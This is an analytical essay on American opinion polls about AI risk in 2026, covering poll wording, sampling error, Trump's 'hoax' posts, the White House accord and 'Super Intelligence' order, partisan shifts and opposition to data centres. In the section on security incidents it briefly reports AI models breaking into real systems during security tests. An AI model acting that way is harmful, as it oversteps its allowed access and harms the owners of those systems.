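| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, about 25% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |

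The table doesn't show a trend, because the two pollsters asked different questions. Public First, polling for Politico, asked how large the risk of extinction was, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably call it very small and still be very concerned. Politico's first three answers add up to 63% and Quinnipiac's first two to 73%, but that difference doesn't show that fear of extinction rose in the roughly two weeks between the polls. "Moderate" is also vague, since it may mean a 5% chance to one respondent and 40% to another.

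The 73% figure is also easy to confuse because it appeared three times that month. Only Quinnipiac's 73% was about human survival. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% prioritized safe development over staying ahead of other countries, and 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

Coxon and Hubinger were mainly worried about systems that nobody could control, but the 73% would also have included respondents worried about people misusing AI, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. The figure therefore does not show that three-quarters of Americans agreed with Coxon. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

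Many people took the danger seriously but did not trust the executives describing it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% of the sample (73 + 74 − 100) were both concerned and distrustful. A smaller group, 26% in Politico's poll, thought AI leaders were issuing the warnings as a marketing stunt, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Distrust may even add to concern, because a dangerous technology is more worrying when people you do not trust control it.

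The polls got different answers about policy mostly because they offered different options. Politico's respondents could support a pause (48%), support carrying on (31%) or say they did not know. No option clearly fit someone who wanted slower development but no halt. Quinnipiac offered four options: 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. If all of the 30% would have backed Politico's pause, support would reach 48% with just 18 points from the 47% who chose slowing down. CBS News also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

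The poll question closest to Amodei's actual proposal attracted less notice. Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% said yes. The question is better than most because it mentions the trade-off, but it doesn't specify how long the delay would be or who would write the standards.

Public First also asked its questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same three days. According to the Ukrainian site Irtafax, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across these five countries and the United States, and between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of human destruction. Americans did not stand out, even though the companies, the resignation and the president who rejected a slowdown were all American. This may mean that the amount of coverage mattered little, or that Europeans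 and Canadians had been reading the same news. Polls from before 8 September in each country would help show which explanation is right.

### Did concern rise?

Reuters/Ipsos polls asked about AI's effect on society in both August and September, so this question is the best available for detecting a change in September. The share who called the effect negative rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since Ipsos first asked in March.

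That rise is within the range that chance alone would produce. Each poll has its own sampling error, so the margin for the difference between them is larger than the margin for either. If Ipsos interviewed as many people in August as in September, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.038

The margin of error for the change between the two polls is 3.8 percentage points, which is larger than the observed rise of 3. It grows to about 4.2 if we use the pollster's published margin of 3 points for each survey, which is slightly wider than the formula gives. Even using the 3.8-point calculation, August's poll would have needed about 4,800 respondents for the rise to be statistically significant.

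The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven, so a result inside the margin of error does not show that opinion stood still. The record high adds only a little evidence of a rise. If opinion had not moved and Ipsos had taken just three readings, the last would still have been the highest a third of the time.

Even if the three-point rise was real and came entirely from people who had followed news of the companies' call for a slowdown, concern in that group would have risen by 4.3 points (3 ÷ 0.69), a net change of about one person in 23. That is a small response to two weeks in which the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that their technology could endanger humanity.

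Answers to other repeated questions changed little over longer periods. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that 62% of voters thought AI could threaten the future of humankind, about the same as in August 2025. The months between those polls included the restricted release of Mythos, the summer's security incidents and all the September warnings. The share could have risen much further, since 38% did not agree. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

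Americans were evidently uneasy about AI before September, though more about its effects on politics and the economy than about extinction. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on Chapman University's survey of Americans' fears, for which researchers collected data that spring. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, the first time AI had entered the top ten.

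YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports its poll for *The Economist* of 18–21 September. The title is hard to reconcile with a flat line at 62%, unless the polls capture different kinds of change. A yes-or-no question about whether AI could threaten humanity, like Pew's three-way question, does not measure intensity. If many people went from mildly to seriously worried, the 62% would stay the same, but the share who call the risks very serious would rise. Pollsters looking for the effect of September's warnings should therefore repeat the questions that measure intensity.

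As in Pew's surveys, political groups have moved apart. Concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

### Warnings and security incidents

Even a large rise in public worry in September would have been hard to attribute to the warnings, because AI companies had also been disclosing real security incidents. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack over the summer. The Free Press Journal reports that in the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. People who became more worried may have been reacting to these incidents rather than to the warnings.

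If people had learned of the OpenAI incident by the time Ipsos interviewed them in August, the 36% would already include its first effect, and the later rise would reflect September's news. But the Engagious focus groups of July and August suggest that most people had not heard of it. The warnings could then have affected opinion largely by telling people about the incident. Coxon and Amodei both cited it, and Amodei based half his case on it.

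This makes the separate effects hard to define as well as measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of people are worried if they hear nothing, 53% if they hear only a warning, 54% if they hear only about a break-in, and 62% if they hear about both. The warning adds 3 points when people have not heard about the break-in and 8 when they have. There is no single answer to how much of the 12-point rise the warning caused, because 5 of those points appear only when people hear about both.

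An experiment could estimate all four figures by showing random groups of people one message, the other, both or neither. It would work best with people who had not yet heard either message, but few of them were left after September. Alberto thinks the essay probably found a receptive audience because Coxon's resignation had put safety in the mainstream and the hacks had made the danger real. This is a plausible argument for why the two should work together, but it does not measure whether they did.

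### What a panel survey would have needed to show

A panel survey returns to the same people, which makes it better at detecting change than two separate polls. The margin of error then depends on how many people switch their answers. If *u* is the share who move to "negative", *d* the share who move away from it and *n* the number of people, the margin for the net change is:

1.96 × √((u + d − (u − d)²) ÷ n)

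In a panel of 1,277 people, if 6% moved to "negative" and 3% moved away from it, the margin of error would be 1.6 points, so the same three-point rise would be clear. If 18% moved to "negative" and 15% moved away, the margin would be 3.1 points and the rise would again be doubtful. The panel would at least show which of these had happened. Two separate polls cannot show whether few people changed their minds or a third did, with most of the changes cancelling out.

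Pew Research Center already has a panel large enough to detect small changes between surveys. Its *Methodology* (2026) describes a survey of 10,247 members of the American Trends Panel on 9–15 November, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Two surveys of that size could detect a change of about 2 points, even if Pew questioned entirely different people each time.

To attribute a rise in concern to the September warnings, whatever its size, polls would have to show a larger rise among people who encountered the warnings than among those who did not. In a hypothetical panel where 69% followed the news, the share who were concerned might rise from 40% to 46% in that group between August and late September, and from 30% to 32% among everyone else. Something other than the news presumably raised concern by 2 points in both groups. The extra 4 points among people who followed the news, multiplied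 by their 69% share, would account for 2.8 points of the 4.8-point national rise.

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the news. But people who followed the news differ from others in many ways, and their concern may have been rising faster all year, which would make the estimate too high. The pollster would need at least one more survey, from the spring or early summer, to check that the two groups had moved in parallel before 8 September. The estimate could instead be too low, because people who ignored the news may have heard about it from friends.

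Interviewers should also ask about concern before they ask about the news, because a respondent who has just heard the companies' warnings described may give a more worried answer. They should ask about the hacking incidents separately. The panel would need another round with the same people in November or December, since a rise in concern that lasted three weeks would mean something different from one that lasted three months.

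### October and November

The companies kept issuing warnings after September, so a lack of new warnings does not explain any fall in public attention that autumn. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, which included principles for legislation. It also included a speed limit, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as meant to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely.

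A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,705 adults that ended on 9 November, six days after the midterm elections, asked what the new Congress should focus on in its first 100 days. Nine in ten said the cost of living, and smaller shares named AI regulation, immigration reform or climate change, according to The Straits Times' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*. The Iran war had pushed up fuel prices, and new tariffs had added to inflation.

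This does not show that interest in AI had fallen since September. Prices would almost certainly have come first then too, and in Wlezien's terms, AI can move down the list because prices have become more of a problem, without anyone caring less about AI. Respondents could also evidently support more than one priority, so they did not have to drop AI to choose something else. A more direct test would be to ask the same adults in December whether they had followed the news about Amodei's second essay, and compare the result with September's 69%.

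## The White House reply: "hoax", a voluntary accord and a new name for AI

President Trump rejected the labs' call for a slowdown within a day of Amodei's essay. Later in September 2026, he called the talk of catastrophe a hoax, then signed a safety agreement with six companies and, on the same day, ordered federal agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence". Each of these three moves framed AI differently. Democrats had already become more worried about AI than Republicans, so it is hard to tell how much he added to the partisan divide.

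### The hoax posts

On 13 September, while in Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force (Stan, *‘I am the Hoax Buster’*, 2026). The next day he published nine posts on Truth Social about AI, Iran and other subjects, which The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) quotes at length. In the longest, he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another, he wrote that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change, and that they would turn out to be working for people who did not have America's interests in mind.

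Trump's posts contain all of Entman's framing elements. He presented the campaign against AI, rather than AI itself, as the problem and blamed it on a "SICK conspiracy" among his opponents. He judged it close to treason because, he said, only China was happy about it. His remedy was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had.

Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was rewriting a complicated debate in the partisan language he has used for a decade. That could make the posts an effective elite cue, because most Republicans already have an opinion of the Russia investigation, while few have one on whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

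Trump was more careful when he spoke. He phoned the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax" and that the robots would not take over. But he also said that "we have to be careful" and act prudently without stopping an industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. His denial that AI would take over the world is compatible with thinking it carries smaller risks.

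He gave no source for some of his supporting claims, including the claim that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. A day later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called for safeguards to stop AI getting out of control.

### The case against new rules

Vice President Vance and David Sacks made the argument less personally. Vance told reporters it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared their request to a Trojan horse. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* interprets this as a worry that large firms wanted an advantage over their competitors. Vance had made the same argument in Paris in 2025.

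Sacks said on 16 September that the country had seen "this fear-mongering playbook, over and over again". He attributed public concern to advocacy campaigns and media coverage, according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*. He thought new regulation was unnecessary because developers should be responsible for the safety of their products and would be liable if something went wrong. Trump had also written that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

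The administration mainly argues that existing law is enough, that new rules might protect the largest companies, and that a slowdown would give up America's lead over China. Trump added that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history.

The argument about existing law works best for ordinary accidents. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the victim can usually show what it lost and sue, and no regulator has to predict the break-in. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage larger than its own value. A firm worth $1 trillion that might cause $10 trillion of damage stands to lose at most a tenth of that amount, so liability alone gives it too little reason to be careful.

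Trump and Vance also disagreed about what regulation would do to the companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would do that, the leaders are risking their own companies by asking for them, which is evidence that they are sincere and not running a hoax. Vance's version doesn't have this problem, because a company that expects to gain from regulation has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Both men could be right if the executives expect mild rules but would get harsh ones. In that case, the executives have misjudged the politics and are not necessarily lying about AI.

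Conservative broadcasters repeated the comparison with climate change almost immediately. *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, a hostile account in the left-leaning National Memo, quotes Sean Hannity, Laura Ingraham, Jesse Watters and Ben Shapiro. Fox host Will Cain said "vested interests" had used the same fears to set nuclear power back half a century.

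Some of Trump's allies disagreed. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, told a conference that the country needed time to make the right decision and rejected the idea that anyone who wanted to slow down was supporting China. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause at the same event. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* reports that Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley wanted Congress to take up the issue, but House Speaker Mike Johnson did not. Cruz told the AI companies, "If you’re about to destroy the world, how about, don’t," and opposed relaxing antitrust law so that they could coordinate.

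### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after the posts, nearly two dozen technology leaders came to lunch at the White House. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

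The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems by accident.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
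4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and creates no regulator. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that it has no enforceable safety thresholds. The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into law.

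The six companies had reasons to sign whether or not they feared catastrophe. Many developers already had internal safety teams, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. The accord covers roughly the first of the three steps in Amodei's essay, although he had asked for evaluators to have employee-level access. None of the accord's four layers limits the pace of development. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow down. It also notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group in 2023.

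The accord's framing is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", because Trump signed a document that treats hacking by AI models as a problem companies need to prevent. Signing it does not mean he had accepted the warnings about extinction, since a person can worry about hacking and still dismiss talk of robot armies. The text was also general enough for each side to describe it in its own terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" under Trump's leadership, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

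The administration later took more practical steps. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. In November its members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents and ways to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks, but they announced no compulsory reporting.

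### "Super Intelligence"

Trump had wanted a new name for AI for more than a year. At an AI summit in July 2025, he said of the word "artificial", "I can’t stand it", and told a laughing audience he meant it, according to The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*. On 21 September 2026 he polled his Truth Social followers on alternatives, and the next day he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made intelligence seem fake.

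On 29 September, a few hours after the lunch, Trump signed the order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full. Its stated reason is that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of these technologies". Agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and will "not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

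The order changes very little in law. It applies only to the executive branch, and agencies do not have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so the laws that agencies administer still use the term "artificial intelligence". The order's definition of Super Intelligence comes from one of those laws and covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it probably includes ordinary spam filters. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

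AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people. Simon Coghlan, who lectures in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said the new name exaggerates what current AI can do and doubted that it would stick, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. The new name could also complicate legislation. Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, which would cover spam filters under the order's definition, so a bill would need its own definition of the term.

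The order comes close to what Druckman calls an equivalency effect, because it gives the same technology a different name. The two names have different associations, though, and the new one could backfire. Trump picked an optimistic-sounding word, but 69% of respondents in the Blue Rose Research survey in March already expected superintelligence to be harmful. Opinion on the future of AI was almost evenly split. Crowell & Moring cites a poll in which 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence", but a preference for the familiar name does not show that the new one makes anyone more worried. A pollster could test whether it does by using each name with a random half of a sample.

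On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY". Gulf News' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* notes that he did not say what would happen to them. Meta and Musk had begun to use the new term, although the order did not apply to them.

Two months later, officials were mostly using the new name, but inconsistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, Newsweek, 6 December 2026) reports that the State Department described its Pax Silica supply-chain initiative as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" on a page that then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Some of this is awkwardness rather than resistance, since a project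 called AXIS, for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", would lose its acronym if it switched to "SI".

Open resistance to the new name came from outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of what the federal government did. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near actual superintelligence. Trump has meanwhile become slightly less confident about the word "super", saying on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

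### Concern by party before September

Fear of AI was more common among Trump voters than Biden voters a few years before the hoax posts presented it to Republicans as a Democratic cause. In May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 worried about AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Messenger's *Majority of Americans Believe AI is a Risk to Humans*.

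Pew Research Center's surveys show a switch in which party is more worried about AI. The table gives the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Survey | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| December 2022 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| August 2023 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
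| August 2024 | 55 | 46 | +9 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| June 2026 | 49 | 56 | −7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, worry rose by 14 points in one party and 15 in the other, so whatever alarmed Americans that year had little to do with party. Afterwards, it fell ten points among Republicans and rose ten among Democrats. These changes largely cancelled out, so the national figure stayed flat.

The last of these surveys took place in June 2026, nearly three months before the posts, so the posts cannot have caused any of this change. Nine points of the ten-point fall in Republican concern had occurred by June 2025, before the White House published its AI Action Plan. Trump's earlier words and actions could still have contributed. Republican concern fell by five points between August 2024 and June 2025, when he won the election, returned to office and sent Vance to Paris to argue against regulation.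 But it had already fallen by four points in the year before August 2024.

Democrats account for most of the movement since 2024, rising ten points while Republicans fell six. They account for nearly all of the change in views on jobs, so Republicans following their president cannot explain it. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 68%.

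After 2023, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among moderates in either party. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a similar rise among liberals. In its December 2025 poll of registered voters, the share who were extremely or very worried had risen by 13 points among liberals in two years, compared with seven points among all voters.

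### The party gaps afterwards

Three polls from the time of the posts or the following weeks give results by party. The Blaze reports the first, by Politico and Public First, which grouped people by their 2024 vote.

| Poll | Statement | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72 | 61 | 11 |
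| Politico, 13–15 September | AI development should pause | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | High risk of human extinction | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | AI is bad for society | 63 | 47 | 16 |

The gaps between the parties look larger in the later polls, but the questions differ too much to treat them as a trend. In the Politico poll, 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and the difference came mainly from those who called the risk "significant". A question about the pace of development may divide the parties more than one about extinction because it is closer to the dispute over regulation. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported a poll from before the posts in which Democrats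 were also more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast.

The posts did not persuade most Republicans that there was nothing to worry about. Most Republicans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of what the president was calling a hoax that week, and more than half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll still thought AI was developing too fast.

Republicans were also divided over Trump's handling of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's report of the October poll, puts his approval on the issue at 80% among Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement and 49% among other Republicans. This gap fits the idea that trust in Trump shapes views of AI, but we would also expect it if MAGA Republicans approved of nearly everything he did and had no particular opinion about AI.

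### What would show that the president's words mattered

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people have to notice a message before it can influence them, and that they resist messages they recognise as coming from the other side. Attentive citizens in both parties tend to move together when their leaders agree, but they move furthest apart when their leaders split, because they know which side their own leaders took.

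If the hoax posts worked in this way, concern should have dropped most among Republicans who follow politics closely. Pew's earlier figures fit Zaller's account, since strong liberals and conservatives usually pay more attention than moderates. They fit cultural cognition equally well, because conservatives who dislike regulation may have become less worried about AI once that worry came to imply regulating it, whoever was president.

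Edward Carmines and James Stimson, in *Issue Evolution* (1989), traced how the American parties divided over race. The parties in Congress diverged first, and the public followed over many years. Party leaders have not finished dividing over AI. A Republican who trusts Bannon or Hawley can worry about AI without feeling disloyal, so the hoax frame may be weaker than it would be if every prominent Republican repeated it.

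The best evidence that Trump in particular can move Republicans comes from an experiment by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Trump had at various times supported both liberal and conservative versions of the same policies, so they could truthfully tell some people that he favoured one version and others that he favoured the opposite. Many Republicans moved toward the version they heard he favoured, especially strong partisans and people who knew little about politics. The experiment made sure that everyone heard the cue, which inattentive people often miss in ordinary life, so the result need not contradict Zaller.

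Political leaders can also push their opponents towards the opposite view. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), argued that Republicans became sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to the Democratic politicians who were prominent in news coverage of it. Similarly, Democrats may have become more worried about AI because Trump and several technology executives were promoting it together. If so, calling the danger a hoax would raise concern among Democrats as well as lower it among Republicans.

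To separate any of this from the existing drift, a pollster would have to ask the same question on both sides of 14 September. On Pew's measure, the gap moved by 16 points between August 2024 and June 2026, or about 0.7 points a month. At that rate it would have grown by another three points or so between June and November without any posts. Pew ran surveys in both months, with margins of error of 1.8 and 1.4 points for the whole sample. If each party makes up about half of the sample, the margin for a change in the gap between them is:

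2 × √(1.8² + 1.4²) ≈ 4.6 points

The gap would therefore have to grow by roughly eight points before any effect of the posts, or of anything else that happened that autumn, stood out clearly from the trend. A smaller effect could go undetected.

Separate polls can also mislead because people change party. Suppose 59 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI, and 15 of the worried ones stop calling themselves Republicans. The party now has 44 worried members out of 85, or 52%. The share of Republicans who are worried has fallen by seven points, although nobody feels differently about AI. A panel that recorded people's party at the start would reveal this.

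The Politico poll happens to provide a test, since its interviews began the day before the posts and ended the day after. Comparing Republicans who answered on 13 September with those who answered on 15 September would show whether there was an immediate drop. The groups would be small, though, and people who answer an online survey on its first day may differ from those who answer on its last. An experiment that randomly attributed the hoax claim to Trump or to other speakers would be more reliable. It would show what his name adds to the argument, but not how many people his posts reached.

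### Where majorities of both parties agree

Democrats and Republicans differ less over what the government should do about AI than over how dangerous it is. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the AP-NORC survey considered it highly important for the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

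Support for regulation crossed party lines both before and after the posts. In a February–March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In the October ABC poll, about two-thirds said the government was not doing enough, including 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The wording was slightly different and the Republican majority was narrow, but it remained after a month of messaging that AI needed only a strong president. Majorities of both parties also saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers or destroy many jobs.

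Democrats and Republicans have continued to agree on caution throughout the period of sorting. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 poll in which 75% of each party preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, ran the poll and described the careful option as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists, so the figure probably overstates support for caution. A Fox News (2026) poll in May asked about protecting the public interest, which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put first.

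Democrats and Republicans agree less on how to achieve this. In the same Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This split is a serious obstacle to the third step of Amodei's plan, an agreement with authoritarian governments, even among voters who share his wish for caution.

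## Data centres: opinion where people can see the effects for themselves

Most people cannot judge whether AI might escape human control, so their view of the claim depends a great deal on who makes it. Data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, are easier to judge. People who live beside one can hear its cooling equipment and see how much land it covers, and every household gets an electricity bill. If frames work mainly on people who cannot check them, companies and politicians should have found it hard to persuade the public to accept these buildings.

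### Direct experience and the news

The communication researcher Harold Zucker argued in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* (1978) that the news has less influence on "obtrusive" issues, meaning those people experience in their own lives. Shoppers, for example, notice rising prices whether or not television covers them. Zucker compared television coverage of six issues with the share of Gallup respondents who named each as the country's most important problem. Coverage tended to rise before that share did for pollution, drug abuse and energy, which he classed as unobtrusive, but not for the cost of living, unemployment and crime.

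Zucker studied salience, so applying the idea to framing extends it beyond the original research. Someone kept awake by a data centre's hum can weigh that experience against an advertisement about jobs, while someone 200 miles away has only other people's accounts. The benefit frame should therefore be least persuasive near data centres, and neighbours' opinions should differ from everyone else's.

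Crime fits Zucker's distinction poorly, because most people are not victims in a given year and learn about it largely from the news. The same issue can be obtrusive for one person and unobtrusive for another, and this is also true of data centres.

### The benefit frame

President Trump called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history and said that towns which refused them would end up "backwards and poor", according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). The Pulse of NH reported that he argued data centres would enrich communities and help the United States defeat China in AI.

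Companies made a similar case. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026) reports that Meta spent more than $6 million in late 2025 on advertisements in eight states and Washington, D.C., about data centres' benefits to local economies. OpenAI and Microsoft promised to pay the energy costs their data centres cause, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google described ways to use less water.

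The promise of jobs is limited because a data centre takes many people to build but few to run. CBS News' *More favor than oppose data centers in their area* (2026) reports a June poll in which half of Americans expected more local jobs in the short term, but far fewer expected them to last. Its title contradicts the poll's finding that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one.

Opinion was split on the benefits that companies advertised. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) found in August that 22% of Americans thought data centres mostly good for local jobs and 24% mostly bad, with almost the same split on tax revenue. On the environment, home energy costs and the quality of life nearby, only 4% thought they were mostly good.

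Residents cannot easily check the tax argument either. Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies to companies, found that 14 states did not properly disclose how much revenue they lose to data centre tax breaks, and that three states together lose more than $1 billion a year.

### Political committees and their advertisements

AI companies, executives and investors also funded election campaigns. Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favour light national rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First Action, which is separate from the London pollster Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February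 2026.

Leading the Future's early advertisements often had little to do with AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, was running for Congress, and one of the group's affiliates attacked him over his past work for Palantir, which sells software to the immigration authorities. Public First Action's early advertisements were closer to its cause, praising Senator Marsha Blackburn for trying to protect children online and Senator Pete Ricketts for trying to keep advanced chips from China.

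This makes the committees' spending a poor test of the benefit frame. A voter who turned against Bores over immigration had not heard an argument for data centres. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports, as its largest figure, that Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, but much of that went to Republicans and conservative groups in general, so it is a poor test too.

Capital B also repeats a claim by Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes data centres, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns against data centres by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, the industry got very little for its money, though opposition might have been higher without the advertisements. A researcher could test this by comparing the change in opinion in the eight states where Meta advertised with the change in similar states where it did not.

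### A year of falling support

The data firm Heatmap Pro asked registered voters four times in a year whether they would support a data centre near their home. In August 2025, 43% were in favour and 42% against. Strong opposition then rose from 24% to 37% in February 2026, 54% in May and 61% in August, according to *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* (2026). By then total opposition had reached 75%. The pollster contacted the 2,045 voters in the August 2026 sample by text message on 8–13 August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

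In the ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9–13 October, 72% opposed a new data centre in their community. Other pollsters found lower figures, partly because they let people answer without taking a side. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 61% were opposed, 14% were in favour and 25% were neither, so opponents made up about four-fifths of those who took a side.

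Republicans turned against data centres despite the president's support for them. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 31% in January to 47% in August, and in the October poll 58% of Republicans opposed one in their own community. Yet Republicans had become less worried about AI in general since 2023. We would expect this contrast from Zucker's distinction, because a leader's word should count for less when people have other evidence.

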